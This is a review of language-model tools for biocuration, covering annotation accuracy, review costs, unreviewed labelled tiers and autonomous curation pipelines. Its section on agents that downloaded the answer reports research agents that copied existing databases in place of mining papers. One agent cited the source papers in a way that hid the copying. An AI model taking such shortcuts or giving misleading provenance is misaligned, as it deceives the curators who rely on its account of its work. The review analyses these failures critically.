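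| AutoMAxO | which treatment, symptom and disease an abstract connects, and how | a table of candidates with excerpts, and fields for correcting the terms |
| Gemma study | which mouse strains or cell lines the researchers used, and which term fits each | the proposed terms with supporting quotations |
| MatrixCurator | the names of anatomical traits and of the states each can take | a completed data file that people can read |

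The Reactome workflow leaves the most work to the curator. The curator enters a gene, and conventional software predicts pathways from the proteins that the gene's product interacts with. A language model then scores PubMed abstracts for relevance and summarises the best matches. The result is a page of prose with references, but Reactome stores individual reactions, so the curator still has to build the record.

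Wu and colleagues first ran the workflow on an old release of Reactome, using 545 genes that curators had added since. The workflow produced summaries for 326 of them. These summaries resembled the curators' annotations of the same genes much more closely than randomly paired annotations did. This is a weak test because a vague summary of roughly the right topic would pass it.

A more demanding test involved 19 genes that curators were working on. They rated the output good for four, acceptable for seven and bad for eight. For the gene *HABP2*, the model described the protein as interacting with FSAP, which is another name for the same protein. For others, it returned papers about a gene's partners instead of the gene itself. Bad output could be time-consuming, and the curators recorded 41 minutes each on three of the eight failures. The team has since added experimentally confirmed interactions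 and a stricter relevance check, and moved to a newer model, so the current version may do better.

AutoMAxO goes further and fills in a complete record. One example states that copper chelator therapy, which removes excess copper, prevents cirrhosis in Wilson disease. The record must name the disease because the same drug would be useless for cirrhosis caused by hepatitis C. GPT-4 extracts the parts of each record from titles and abstracts, and other software matches them to terms in three ontologies. The curator can accept a well-matched candidate with one click or find the right term with an autocomplete field.

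*Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease* reports a trial on 37 diseases. The tool produced 15,676 candidates from 6,299 abstracts, and the experts accepted 958, or 6.1%. This rate somewhat understates the tool's precision, because the reviewers also rejected candidates that duplicated existing entries, but the great majority of its drafts were still of no use.

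The trial still produced records at a reasonable pace. Generating and reviewing the candidates took one to two hours per disease and gave an average of 26 accepted annotations, or one every two to five minutes. A low acceptance rate is tolerable if curators can reject a bad draft in seconds. With over 400 candidates per disease, they had 8 to 17 seconds for each, although the software grouped the candidates, so there may have been fewer to review. The researchers didn't measure the time saved over manual work, and one physician made the final decisions.

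Approval didn't guarantee that the records were specific, either. The paper gives one example annotation for each disease, and in nine of the 37 the symptom is "phenotypic abnormality", a term that covers almost any symptom. For example, it is true that gene therapy treats a phenotypic abnormality in spinal muscular atrophy, but a doctor learns little from that.

The Gemma study is much larger. Rogic and colleagues gave GPT-4o the description of each experiment and, where available, parts of the published paper. For mouse strains, the prompt included all 156 possible terms. The list of 46,032 cell lines was too long to include, so the model named the cell line in its own words and then chose from the 50 most similar terms found by a search program. GPT-4o annotated 77% of 6,013 mouse experiments and 59% of 3,377 cell-line experiments entirely correctly. In one failure, the model correctly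 identified "BJ cells", but the search ranked the right term 87th, so it was not among the 50 options.

The quotations helped make some errors easier to catch. In one case the model reported the strain FVB/NJ where the text mentioned only FVB. The passage it quoted had the correct name, so a curator who compared the two would notice the mistake. But quotations can't reveal a strain that the model overlooked, and it missed at least one strain in 1,286 of the 1,377 mouse experiments it got wrong. To find missing strains, a curator has to go back to the description of the experiment, which uses up some of the time saved.

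For the published version of the study, the team added models from 2026. On a sample of 500 mouse experiments, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Claude Opus 4.7 showed a statistically significant improvement over GPT-4o. Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to prefer the most general strain consistent with the evidence, significantly reduced errors. Better instructions may therefore matter more than a newer model for some tasks, particularly where the source text is inconsistent.

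MatrixCurator does a more clerical task. Biologists who study evolution record anatomical traits in large grids, with a row for each species and a column for each trait. Some files contain only the grid, without the names that explain what the columns and codes mean. The tool finds those names in the published paper and adds them to the file. Berardini (2026) presents it as a proof of concept that reduces manual work. The model doesn't have to judge an experiment, but if it skipped one trait in a list of 200, every later name could end up on the wrong column.

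The range of tasks is also growing. In January 2026, Wood and colleagues knew of no published example of AI extracting detailed, standardised phenotypes (an organism's observable traits). By May, Balhoff and Lapp had used agents to link written descriptions of phenotypes to ontology terms (*Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, 2026).

### Does curator time still limit output?

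The main objection to approving every record is that curator time remains the bottleneck. GOFlowLLM can process its 6,996 articles in a weekend, but curators would need 150 to 300 hours to review the 1,785 papers with candidate annotations, at 5 to 10 minutes each. A faster model wouldn't shorten that review. Wood and colleagues accept that curator capacity will remain a significant bottleneck in the near term.

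The reply is that each hour of a curator's time now goes much further. Curating the same 1,785 papers by hand would take about 890 hours, so the tool multiplies output by three to six. That assumes the 5 to 10 minutes include the correction of bad drafts. If they don't, and the curator starts again from scratch whenever a draft is wrong, the average time per paper is

r + (1 − p) × m

where *r* is the time to review a draft, *p* is the share of drafts that are right, and *m* is the time to curate a paper by hand. With *m* at 30 minutes and *p* at 87%, this comes to between 9 and 14 minutes, and the gain falls to between two and three times. The formula also shows when drafting isn't worth the trouble. If only half the drafts are right, review has to take less than half as long as curation by hand, or the curator would be better off without the tool.

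Even working two or three times as fast could be enough for some databases, because so few papers need curating. UniProt's curators, for example, would have to work about two and a half times as fast to keep up with every paper that suits manual curation. Wood and colleagues suggest that 2 to 3 million papers may be curatable across all databases, many of them already curated. It would take 150 curators about five years to curate 2.5 million papers at half an hour each, and a little over a year at seven and a half minutes each.

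These estimates are optimistic. The half-hour figure comes from microRNA papers, which are unusually uniform, and a paper that yields 50 annotations takes far longer. Curators also do other work, such as defining new ontology terms and correcting old ones. If drafting and reading take up half of a curator's week, and AI makes that work four times faster, total output rises by only 60%.

The tools also create new work. Curators have to write the instructions, supply test data and rate the output, then rate it again when a new model replaces the old one. Wood and colleagues attribute most of the cost of developing an agent to this evaluation, because the software itself is now cheap to write. They say many organisations that adopt such systems expect productivity to fall for a while before it improves.

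Authors could check AI-drafted annotations of their own papers, which would provide more review without more curators. Wood and colleagues think this could work if the drafts are accurate and complete enough and the process is quick. Authors know what they measured and would spot a missing result faster than anyone else. But they know less about GO's terms and standards, and they have a stake in how the database presents their findings, so a curator would probably still need to check the annotations.

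## Publishing AI annotations before review, under a label

If a curator must approve every draft annotation before it is published, the correct ones are delayed along with the wrong ones. At its measured accuracy of 87%, GOFlowLLM found the right term for about 1,550 papers in a weekend, which would all have to wait for a curator's review. A database could instead publish the whole batch at once as a second tier, under a label that separates it from the curated records.

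The argument for publishing AI annotations before review is that users have different needs. A biologist deciding which microRNA to test next can tolerate one bad lead in eight, because she can read the relevant passage in the paper before ordering any materials. Someone running an enrichment analysis on several hundred genes never looks at individual records and may want to exclude the unreviewed ones. One database can serve both users if each record has an accurate label showing whether it has been reviewed, and if that label stays with the record when the record is copied elsewhere.

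### Two tiers before language models

For decades, databases have published unreviewed records made by conventional software. The largest example is UniProtKB, which has an expert-curated section, Swiss-Prot, and an automated section, TrEMBL. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*, counted 571,864 proteins in Swiss-Prot and about 245 million in TrEMBL, or roughly 430 unreviewed proteins for each reviewed one.

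Most of the 245 million come from genome sequencing, and no laboratory has studied them individually. The protein-family database InterPro supplies much of the information about them. Its member databases build "signatures", statistical models of what the sequences in a family have in common. Every week, software compares newly deposited sequences with these signatures, and UniProt uses the matches to annotate the proteins automatically. Without the unreviewed section, a biologist looking up a protein from an obscure bacterium would usually find nothing.

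UniProt labels each protein as reviewed or unreviewed in the sequence files that researchers download. The header begins with "sp" for reviewed proteins and "tr" for unreviewed ones. A short script can remove either group, and the label stays with a copied sequence as long as the header is copied too.

GO keeps both kinds of record together and distinguishes them by evidence code. Proteins in an InterPro family receive the family's terms as IEA annotations that name the family as their source, just as RNAs receive terms from Rfam. If a term proves wrong for the family, curators correct it once, and the program can then correct every annotation based on it.

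A language model's annotations don't have this advantage. GOFlowLLM reads each paper separately, so when it makes a mistake about one microRNA, there is no family-level rule for a curator to fix. Some of its errors follow a pattern, such as misreading qRT-PCR results, and a better prompt might remove many of these. Curators have to find the other errors paper by paper.

The reviewed tier also contains errors. *Curation Accuracy of Model Organism Databases* reports 10 errors (1.6%) in a check of 633 curated facts from two databases. Curated records also need upkeep. *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster* (2025) describes a survey of fruit fly enzymes that led to more than 5,000 changes to manual GO annotations, including additions and corrections. So a "reviewed" label means that an expert once judged the evidence and the error rate is probably low.

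### Three cases with language models

RNAcentral hosts the GOFlowLLM annotations and labels them as extracted by a language model. Green and colleagues intend the label to stay until "further review or alternative evaluation" of the whole set. An alternative evaluation would presumably allow RNAcentral to remove the label without a curator reading each annotation, for instance if a large enough audit sample showed that the annotations were accurate. The published check covers 60 of the 1,785 papers, or about 3%.

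RNAcentral also publishes AI-written summaries of the literature on particular RNAs. In *LitSumm*, Green, Ribas and colleagues (2025) describe how they made 4,618 of these at about five cents each. A search program collects sentences that mention the RNA from open-access papers. If there are too many to fit in the prompt, other software groups them by topic and samples from each group. GPT-4 then writes a summary from those sentences, with instructions to cite the papers and add nothing from elsewhere.

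The summary then goes through two automatic checks. First, ordinary code verifies that it has at least one reference for every two sentences and that each cited paper is among the sources. GPT-4 then splits its own summary into separate statements and judges each one true or false against the source sentences, with an explanation. If it judges any false, it uses the explanations to rewrite the summary. The share of summaries passing this second check rose from 82.7% to 91.5% after revision, leaving 392 with unresolved problems.

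It isn't clear what happened to those 392. The LitSumm paper says RNAcentral doesn't display summaries that failed a check, but it also says 4,602 of 4,605 RNAs have a summary on display. The two statements can't both be right, so several hundred summaries with known problems may be public.

The check also misses some errors, because the same model writes the summary and judges it. In one case GPT-4 expanded the abbreviation DFU to "diabetic foot ulcer", although the source sentences mentioned neither diabetes nor ulcers. GPT-4 also tended to overstate findings, for example by calling an RNA a biomarker too early. Green and colleagues found the check especially poor at catching wrong inferences with some indirect support in the sources.

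The paper's headline result is that 94% of the 50 summaries people rated were good or excellent. But each of the three people who rated all 50 judged between five and nine of them inadequate. The professional curator was the strictest, rejecting nine and ticking "false information" for all of them. The 94% figure is probably more favourable because it averages the scores. All the raters were co-authors, which the paper acknowledges as a conflict of interest.

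InterPro went further and used GPT-4 to generate whole entries. PANTHER, one of its largest sources of signatures, supplies no descriptions, so curators had to write them from the literature before they could add a family. Blum and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names and functions of each family's members in Swiss-Prot and asked for a summary. They released 5,491 of these descriptions, then extended the method to names. Between versions 99.0 and 101.0, they generated 3,887 complete entries, about one-twelfth of all InterPro entries.

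This method has two weaknesses that LitSumm's doesn't. The prompt tells GPT-4 to use its own knowledge as well as the Swiss-Prot text, so a sentence in the description may have no traceable source. Many of the families also have only a few members in Swiss-Prot, so a description based on two or three well-studied proteins appears on the page for the whole family, even though other members may have different functions.

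InterPro's labelling is more thorough. The word "AI" appears beside the name, short name and description, and a notice on the page links to an explanation of the method and model, with an example of the input. Curators can approve entries, and later releases include entries they have approved. For entry IPR053140, a curator updated the description and added a supporting paper.

| | GOFlowLLM annotations | LitSumm summaries | InterPro entries |
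|---|---|---|---|
| Published description | January 2026 | February 2025 | November 2024 |
| Label | marked as LLM-extracted | warning about AI content, with a feedback link | "AI" beside each AI-written field, with a page notice |
| Expert review reported | 60 of 1,785 papers | 50 of about 4,600 summaries | an unspecified subset; approval continues entry by entry |
| How users can separate them | the full output is a separate dataset | a search field, and a separate dataset | by the label on each entry; no filter described |

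Blum and colleagues don't say how many of the 3,887 entries curators had approved. The known review rates for the other two sets are 3% and 1%, so most users of these records currently rely on the label alone.

### How one error becomes many

The main objection to this arrangement is that records spread beyond the database that publishes them. GO, for example, has a billion inferred annotations that rest on only 1.2 million experimental ones. In outline, a curator records that a yeast gene repairs DNA, and curators or software then find related genes in other species and conclude that the common ancestor probably had the same function. They assign that function to the ancestor's descendants, perhaps hundreds of them, and other databases import the results.

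If the original annotation is wrong, these steps can produce hundreds of wrong records even when each works correctly. If GOFlowLLM's estimated 240 wrong terms entered GO with experimental codes and each supported the average number of inferred annotations, they would lead to about 200,000 wrong annotations. MicroRNA annotations probably spread much less than average, since most inference concerns proteins, but the calculation shows why GO protects its experimental codes.

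Correcting an annotation doesn't always correct the copies in other databases. GO can recompute its inferences when an annotation changes, because each inferred annotation lists its source, but a database that copied the result without the source can't detect the change. *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, 2026) describes an error involving ureidoglycolate lyase, an enzyme that releases urea. Almost every database listed it as a different enzyme, one that releases ammonia, and the mistake spread to many research projects. The biologist who discovered the mistake found the right function only in MetaCyc, which curators maintain by hand.

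A warning label is easily lost when the text it applies to is reused. RNAcentral's warning about AI content is on the web page, but the summaries are also available through a programming interface and as a bulk download. A researcher who pastes a summary into a grant proposal will probably leave out the warning. *RNAcentral in 2026* (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the database's CC0 licence lets anyone reuse its data without attribution, and calls this best practice for biological databases. The licence does make the data more useful, but it also lets another database republish a summary without saying that a language model wrote it. If that database credits only "RNAcentral", readers may trust the text more, because most of what they know from RNAcentral came from expert databases.

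An error in a LitSumm paragraph mostly misleads the people who read it, because enrichment software can't use prose. A wrong structured annotation can enter thousands of analyses without anyone reading it. But a paragraph may contain ten claims under one warning, and a curator who wants to correct it has to check them all.

### What curators changed in ten genomes

The best recent evidence on the quality of unreviewed records comes from BioCyc, a collection of databases on microbes and a few other organisms. Software annotates the genome each database starts from, and curators then revise some of the databases using the literature. Caspi and colleagues compared ten bacterial databases before and after curation and found that curators had changed the names of 6,753 of the 26,126 proteins, an average of 25.6% per genome.

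That figure overstates the problem, since many of the changes were matters of style. One curator, for example, changed "APC family permease" to "putative transporter, APC family". Caspi and colleagues had curators examine 1,907 of the changes. Averaged across genomes, 53% of those changes altered what the name implied about the protein's function. By this estimate, curation substantively changed the names of about 13% of the proteins in a typical genome, with a range from 5% in *Streptococcus pneumoniae* to 23% in *Staphylococcus aureus*.

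Even a substantive change doesn't always mean that the old name was false. Caspi and colleagues count four kinds:

- A protein with no known function gains one.
- One function replaces another.
- A general function becomes more specific, such as "MFS transporter" becoming "nicotinamide transporter".
- A specific function becomes more general, such as "malonate permease" becoming "putative transporter".

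The first and third kinds fill a gap or add detail, while the second and fourth correct a false claim in the record. The paper doesn't give a count for each kind, so the share of false names could be well below 13%. It could also be higher, since curators could correct only the names of proteins studied in the laboratory, and nobody knows how many of the others have the wrong name.

This uncertainty affects a calculation in the paper. If 13.5% of a genome's proteins are misannotated, and a researcher picks ten genes independently, the chance that at least one is misannotated is 1 − (1 − 0.135)¹⁰, or 77%. If half of the substantive changes only added information, the rate of false names among all the proteins would be 6.75%, and the chance would fall to about 50%. That is still high enough to make a researcher check the genes that matter most to her.

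The errors also affected the predicted metabolic pathways, because BioCyc's software infers them from an organism's list of enzymes. Curators added or removed an average of 90 pathways per organism. In the lactic acid bacterium *Lactiplantibacillus plantarum*, they removed 74 and added 69.

The *S. pneumoniae* result suggests that earlier curation helps. A laboratory that studies the species had already curated its genome, and only 18% of the name changes that BioCyc's curators made there were substantive. Caspi and colleagues work on BioCyc and have an interest in showing that its curation is valuable, but they say explicitly that they measured how often annotations changed, not how much more accurate the databases became.

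They also cite older estimates of error in annotated genomes. In a 1999 comparison, three separate annotations of one small bacterial genome disagreed on 8% of its genes, and a 2001 analysis suggested that as many as 30% of genome annotations might be wrong. These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 8% figure counts only disagreements, so it leaves out any error that all three annotations share.

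### How much of this applies to language models

All of these figures concern software that infers a protein's function from its sequence, whereas GOFlowLLM and LitSumm read papers in which someone has tested the function. The 13% from BioCyc and the 30% from 2001 therefore don't measure how often a language model misreads an experiment. GOFlowLLM also chose the wrong term in about 13% of its sample, but the match with the BioCyc figure is a coincidence.

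The same caution applies to the deep-learning predictions for 295 *E. coli* enzymes, which De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Limitations of current machine-learning models in predicting enzymatic functions for uncharacterized proteins*. By Wood and colleagues' figures, at most about 30 of the 295 predictions might have been both new and correct. A system that had read the literature would have avoided many of the errors, because the contrary evidence was already published.

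A program that copies annotations to related genes spreads errors in the same way whether they came from a curator, a sequence comparison or a language model. The *E. coli* case also shows the limits of a label. The researchers accurately presented the functions as predictions, but a reader couldn't have told from this that most were already known or wrong. She would have needed a measured error rate or an expert's opinion.

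InterPro's AI-written entries fall between the two kinds of system. GPT-4 works from text that curators wrote about a few proteins, but the entry describes every protein that matches the signature. Like the older pipelines, it therefore assumes that what is true of a few proteins is also true of their relatives, so the warnings from studies of sequence-based annotation apply more directly to these entries.

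### Keeping the errors contained

Supporters of a second tier can reply that these are problems of data handling, and that databases already have solutions to some of them. The first remedy is to put the label inside the record as well as on the web page. GO's evidence codes and UniProt's headers work because software can read them. A record from a language model could carry the name and version of the model, the date, the supporting passage and whether a curator has reviewed it. GOFlowLLM already saves its reasoning and evidence for each annotation. But there is no common format that would let other databases interpret the label when they import a record from RNAcentral. Wood and colleagues list a shared way to flag AI output among the things that database teams still need to agree on.

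A more informative label would also help. Every GOFlowLLM annotation is labeled "LLM-extracted", although the tool was much less reliable when it chose inhibition of translation than when it chose either of the other terms. RNAcentral could show the measured accuracy beside each term. Or it could publish only the general term for silencing until a curator confirms the mechanism. The records would then be less detailed but more often correct, since most of the tool's wrong terms were too specific.

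The second remedy is to prevent databases from inferring new records from unreviewed ones. GO already does this by accepting GOFlowLLM annotations only after a curator has approved them. Databases that import directly from RNAcentral would need a similar rule.

The data that developers use to train and test AI systems need the same protection. If GOFlowLLM's wrong annotations ended up in a test set, a later model would score higher for misreading the same qRT-PCR results than for reading them correctly. Developers who download the data can use the label to exclude these records. Text that others have scraped from web pages is harder to exclude, and scraping is common enough that RNAcentral asks people who scrape its site to download its data files instead.

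The third remedy is to withdraw faulty records in bulk, which is easier with a model's output than with a person's. LitSumm's developers plan to regenerate every summary at each release and to keep the old versions, noting which model wrote them. If the sample is representative, GOFlowLLM assigned inhibition of translation to about 300 of its 1,785 papers. RNAcentral could withdraw those in one step and keep the rest. Curators make fewer mistakes, but theirs are more varied and can't be found by searching for a version number.

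These remedies work well between databases that update regularly and preserve the fields they import from each other. They don't reach a spreadsheet on a researcher's laptop or a table in a published paper. The ureidoglycolate error lasted because it had spread to places like these, and a machine-readable label wouldn't have removed it from them.

### The cost of leaving findings out

Leaving a record out can also mislead people. If a gene has no annotation for silencing, enrichment software treats it as having no known role in silencing, even if a paper showing that role was published years ago. Users see no label telling them the annotation is missing. The effect is worst for neglected organisms, including the species covered by GOFlowLLM's output but not by GO's microRNA annotations.

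A rough calculation shows what a user gains and loses by combining the tiers. Suppose the 1,400 microRNA papers curated by hand have an error rate of 1.6%, the rate found in the check of 633 facts, and GOFlowLLM's 1,785 papers have an error rate of 13%.

| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated papers only | about 1,380 | about 20 | 1.6% |
| Both tiers together | about 2,930 | about 260 | 8% |

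The user gets twice as many correct findings and about twelve times as many errors. That's a good trade for a biologist who will check each lead, but a bad one for someone who is building a training set or inferring functions in other species.

The benefit of early publication also depends on how long the records would otherwise wait. One curator could review all of GOFlowLLM's output in one to two months. If RNAcentral or GO can find that time, publishing early gets the records to users only a couple of months sooner. If they can't, the alternative to a labelled record may be no record for years. BioCyc's curators spend two weeks to three months on each genome, and there are more than 100,000 bacterial genomes. Even at two weeks each, curating them all would take one person about 4,000 years. At that scale most records will never be reviewed, and a database without a second tier for unreviewed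 records would have to leave them out.

A label meant to be temporary may therefore become permanent. This makes the default setting important, since many users never change it. A page about a single RNA can reasonably show unreviewed annotations beside the supporting passages, so that readers can judge them. Files used for enrichment analysis or functional inference should leave out unreviewed annotations unless the user asks for them, because nobody is likely to read the passages.

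## Giving agents the whole curation task

With a labelled second tier, experts are still meant to review records eventually. Some researchers would drop expert review of individual records and have experts write the rules and audit samples of the output, while software finds the papers, extracts the findings and publishes them. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark for fruit fly curation, shows the scope of this work. An agent gets the name of a gene and a limit on how many papers it may read, and must return the gene's functions and the relevant anatomical structures and developmental stages.

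### The case for autonomy

Some fields produce papers faster than experts can record them. The Perovskite Database, which experts built by hand, covers solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals. It has about 100 details on each of 42,400 cells from 15,000 papers, but it stops at 2021. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026), in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, estimate that one expert can process perhaps a few dozen papers a year to that standard. Their software found 311 relevant new papers in 106 days. Keeping up with that rate would take about 20 experts, each processing 50 papers a year.

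Experts also disagree. When 13 of them annotated perovskite papers, all the annotators agreed in only 13% of cases. They often disagreed because a paper described several cells together and didn't make clear which measurement belonged to which cell. Software applies the same instructions to every paper. It can repeat a misreading in every paper, but people can then fix all of those errors at once by changing an instruction.

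Uniform processing matters most when the rules change. After GO changed its histone-binding terms, its curators had to revisit more than 2,000 annotations by hand. In *Affinage*, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026) describe a pipeline that wrote a record for nearly every human protein-coding gene for $2,505 in model fees. If they decided to accept a new kind of experiment as evidence, they could change the prompt and rerun the pipeline on the whole genome instead of revising records by hand. To keep up with the literature, they need to rerun it only on genes with new papers.

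The advocates differ in how far they would go. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman want experts to write down what counts as evidence, run the pipeline once for everyone and release the results. They offer the resulting records as a substitute for UniProt's text in other software, but don't propose changing UniProt itself. Shabih and colleagues publish records automatically in a public repository and recommend their design to other sciences. Jones, Zeng and colleagues (2026) go furthest. In *Self Driving Datasets*, they describe their output as more accurate than the curated databases it "would replace".

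Only the system built by Jones and colleagues plans its own work. The other two systems call a language model at fixed steps, so they have little agency in the sense used here, even though nobody approves their records.

### Affinage: one record for every human gene

Affinage starts with a search run by ordinary code, without a language model. The code searches PubMed for papers with the gene's official symbol, or one of up to five other names for it, in the title. If it finds fewer than ten, it searches abstracts as well. It then discards papers that catalogue many genes and papers about a different gene that shares one of the names. It ranks the rest, putting papers mainly about this gene first.

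Next, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the abstracts. In its prompt, cell biologists instruct it to keep a finding only if a direct experiment supports it. An enzyme's activity measured in a test tube qualifies, but a correlation doesn't, nor does a hypothesis that the paper only suggests or goes on to refute. The software stores each finding with its method, date and PubMed identifier.

Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the gene's record from those findings alone, without access to the abstracts. The record has a short account of how the gene works, a dated history of the findings with the questions each left open, and a profile built from controlled vocabularies. The model cites a finding by its number in the list, and code converts the number into a PubMed identifier, so the model can't invent a reference this way.

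On 100 test genes, chosen to include many difficult ones, the two-step versions, which separated reading from writing, produced 77 to 80 substantive accounts. The writing model produced none when the team gave it the abstracts directly.

The model is prompted to write the main account without hedging and to put every doubt in the history. This could mislead users, because a program that imports only the account loses the doubts, much as a researcher who copies a LitSumm summary loses its warning.

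#### What the audit can detect

After the models finish, ordinary code applies ten rules to every record. For example, it flags an account that opens with another gene's symbol or has too many uncited statements. It flagged 206 of 19,293 records, or about 1%. The most common problem, in 66 records, was a citation to a paper outside the set the model had received. This happened when the model wrote out an identifier itself instead of using the finding's number.

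Di Bernardo and Cheeseman describe the audit as a tripwire for structural failures and say it doesn't measure whether the text is correct. An account that misdescribes an experiment will pass if it names the right gene and cites the right paper, so the 1% is not an error rate.

To estimate the error rate, the researchers used Prometheus, a language model from a different family, to compare each claim with the abstracts. It flagged about 4% of the 388 claims for the test genes. The researchers checked every flagged claim by hand and found one real error, a rate of 0.26%. They didn't check the other claims, so the true rate is higher if Prometheus missed any errors. Across the whole genome, Prometheus rated about 2,000 of 97,111 claims as unsupported or contradicted, and nobody has checked those individually.

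The choice of model also affected the results. The test set included 20 genes with no established mechanism, for which the correct output was no account. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote accounts for 19 of them, while three later versions each wrote an account for only one. A database that switched models could therefore gain or lose many records without changing its rules.

The judge compared Affinage with UniProt on 14,590 genes that had a substantial description in both. It preferred Affinage's description for 13,229 genes and UniProt's for 118, and called the rest ties. But it chose the description that the retrieved abstracts supported better, and Affinage had written its descriptions from those same abstracts. UniProt's curators may have relied on full papers, or on papers the search didn't find, so their correct statements could look unsupported. The result is good evidence that Affinage reflects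 its sources, but weak evidence that it is more accurate than UniProt.

#### Missing papers and missing details

Errors in the search can carry through to the finished record. To test whether the model was reciting facts from memory, the team gave it one gene's name with another gene's abstracts. In 18 trials, it never cited a paper from outside the set. It refused to write an account in 8 of them, but in the other 10 it wrote one from the wrong gene's papers. Similarly, in the main test, the record for *SLC16A4* included biology that belongs to its relative *SLC16A3*.

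The search can also miss a paper whose title doesn't name the gene. The audit can't detect this, because it checks a record only against the papers the search retrieved.

Affinage reads only abstracts, so it misses findings that appear only in the body of a paper. The team tested the effect on the 100 genes, although it could obtain the full text of only about 46% of the cited papers. Reading full text produced 16% more findings but made the reading step cost about 15 times as much. The judge nevertheless rated the resulting accounts about the same, preferring the full-text version 20 times and the abstract version 24 times, with 33 ties.

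Di Bernardo and Cheeseman conclude that abstracts are the right default for describing mechanisms across a genome. This is plausible for a paragraph about what a gene does, but it may not hold for a GO annotation on microRNA silencing, where the right term can depend on one messenger RNA measurement that isn't in the abstract.

Affinage is most useful for genes that curators haven't reached. It describes 2,807 genes for which UniProt has no description or only a very short one. For example, UniProt had no function for *LENG8*, and all five papers on the gene's mechanism appeared in 2025 and 2026. Affinage describes a protein that helps send faulty RNA to be destroyed instead of letting it leave the nucleus. Affinage produced no usable account for 1,896 genes, mostly because no one has published how they work. Biologists can use the list of these genes to look for unstudied ones.

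### Starling: from 22.5 million papers to six datasets

Jones and colleagues describe a task to their system, Starling, in one sentence, such as finding every molecule that papers report as able or unable to cross the blood-brain barrier. Starling works on 22.5 million PubMed articles whose licences allow AI use. These articles contain about 2.5 trillion tokens, far too many for a language model to reread for every task. A small model therefore goes through the collection once and tags every mention of 19 kinds of entity, including genes, diseases and small molecules.

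Five agents then do the work:

1. The Proposer writes search filters. One filter for the blood-brain barrier task selects passages that mention a small molecule and also mention either the barrier or the fluid around the brain.
2. The Validator samples the selected passages to estimate how many are relevant. It also samples promising passages that the filters left out.
3. The Investigator examines the irrelevant passages and suggests improvements. The Proposer revises the filters until about 80% of what they select is relevant and at most 15% of the sampled exclusions are, or until it reaches a limit on the number of filters.
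4. The Extractor reads the selected passages and fills in a record for each result, with the supporting text. Before this, the Proposer has tried out free-form extraction on 100 papers, designed the dataset's fields and defined what counts as a valid record.
5. The Judge tests each record on five points, such as whether the passage supports the main value and concerns the right molecule. It discards any record that fails one of them.

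People can change the filters or fields before extraction starts, and the team wrote the fields for chemical reactions by hand. Otherwise the system runs without human input. It produced about 6.3 million records across six subjects, at roughly a tenth of a cent each.

Starling's fields can include details that many curated tables leave out. It records whether a patient has eaten, because that may affect how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream. For a lethal dose, it records the route, such as whether the animal swallowed the substance or was injected with it. In the collected data, the route accounted for more than half of the variation between measurements of the same molecule.

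#### How good are the records?

Jones and colleagues had two stronger language models check at least 3,000 of the surviving records in each subject. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected between 0.6% and 4.7%, and GPT-5.4 between 5.1% and 7.8%. Their rejection rates differed most for links between genes and diseases, where Claude rejected 0.9% and GPT-5.4 rejected 5.7%. Applied to all 6.3 million records, these rates imply that about 100,000 to 370,000 are faulty.

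Before that, six people had checked 50 records on the blood-brain barrier and 50 on lethal doses to test whether a language model could stand in for human reviewers. They passed 97% and 94% respectively, and agreed with the language-model judge about as often as with each other. But these two subjects make up only about 6% of the records. The team reports no similar human check for gene-disease links, which make up almost half.

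The claim that Starling is more accurate than manual curation comes from a comparison with four datasets that chemists use to train and test prediction software. In one, reviewers confirmed that 16.5% of the labels were wrong, compared with 1.7% for Starling. For example, the dataset lists levodopa as unable to enter the brain, although doctors prescribe it for Parkinson's disease because it can.

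This comparison gave Starling an advantage. It included only molecules with at least three Starling records, and the reviewers looked at cases where most of those records disagreed with the dataset's single label. A majority of several papers should be right more often than one record. The team compared Starling with UniProt and ClinVar, a database of genetic variants and disease, only on size and coverage. It didn't measure those databases' error rates, so its results don't show that Starling is more accurate than professionally curated databases.

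A second limitation is that Starling accepts what each paper claims. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that Starling's data therefore don't meet ClinVar's standard, and that without the Judge the system could produce many poor records. The Judge checks a record only against its source, so it would pass an accurate summary of an old paper's claim that the yeast TTT complex remodels chromatin.

#### Agents that downloaded the answer

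The team gave five of the same tasks, all except chemical reactions, to five general research agents, including systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. The team asked for results reported in PubMed but did not limit the method. In 14 of the 25 attempts, the agent downloaded one or more existing databases and reformatted them. It mined only papers in 6 attempts and did both in the other 5.

Downloading is a sensible way to answer the question quickly, and the rows were mostly well formed. But it is a serious problem in curation, because a database would be paying for copies of facts that curators elsewhere had already recorded. It could even import its own old records, which its curators could mistake for independent confirmation. Citations don't always show that rows were copied. In one set of 4,525 rows on drug absorption, every row had a PubMed reference, but the whole set had only four different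 references, because the agent had cited the papers behind the datasets it downloaded.

These agents weren't built for the task, and two of them produced only a plan, which a coding agent had to carry out. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the best possible agent would perform. It does show that a prompt has to specify which sources of evidence are allowed, and that someone has to check which sources the agent used.

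### A solar-cell database that updates itself

Shabih and colleagues' database is called PERLA (perovskite living archive). A program monitors journal feeds, picks out papers on perovskite solar cells and downloads those that are free to read. Claude Sonnet 4 extracts the details of each cell into fixed fields. The software then checks the values and sends the record straight to NOMAD, a public repository for materials data, with a link to the paper. This automatic process has added 7,816 cells from 2,582 papers.

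The software searches the paper for each number the model reports and deletes any it can't find. It allows for different formats, so 0.548 volts matches "548" millivolts. This catches invented numbers, but not real numbers that belong to another cell in the same paper.

Physics catches many of those. A cell's efficiency follows from three other measurements. Under standard light, it is

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor ÷ 100

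with current density in milliamperes per square centimetre, voltage in volts and fill factor, a measure of how much of that current and voltage the cell can deliver at once, in percent. Suppose a paper reports 24, 1.10 and 80 for one cell. Its efficiency should be about 21.1%. If the model takes a voltage of 1.15 from a neighbouring cell, the formula gives 22.1%. The software discards the record, because it allows a difference of only 0.2 percentage points.

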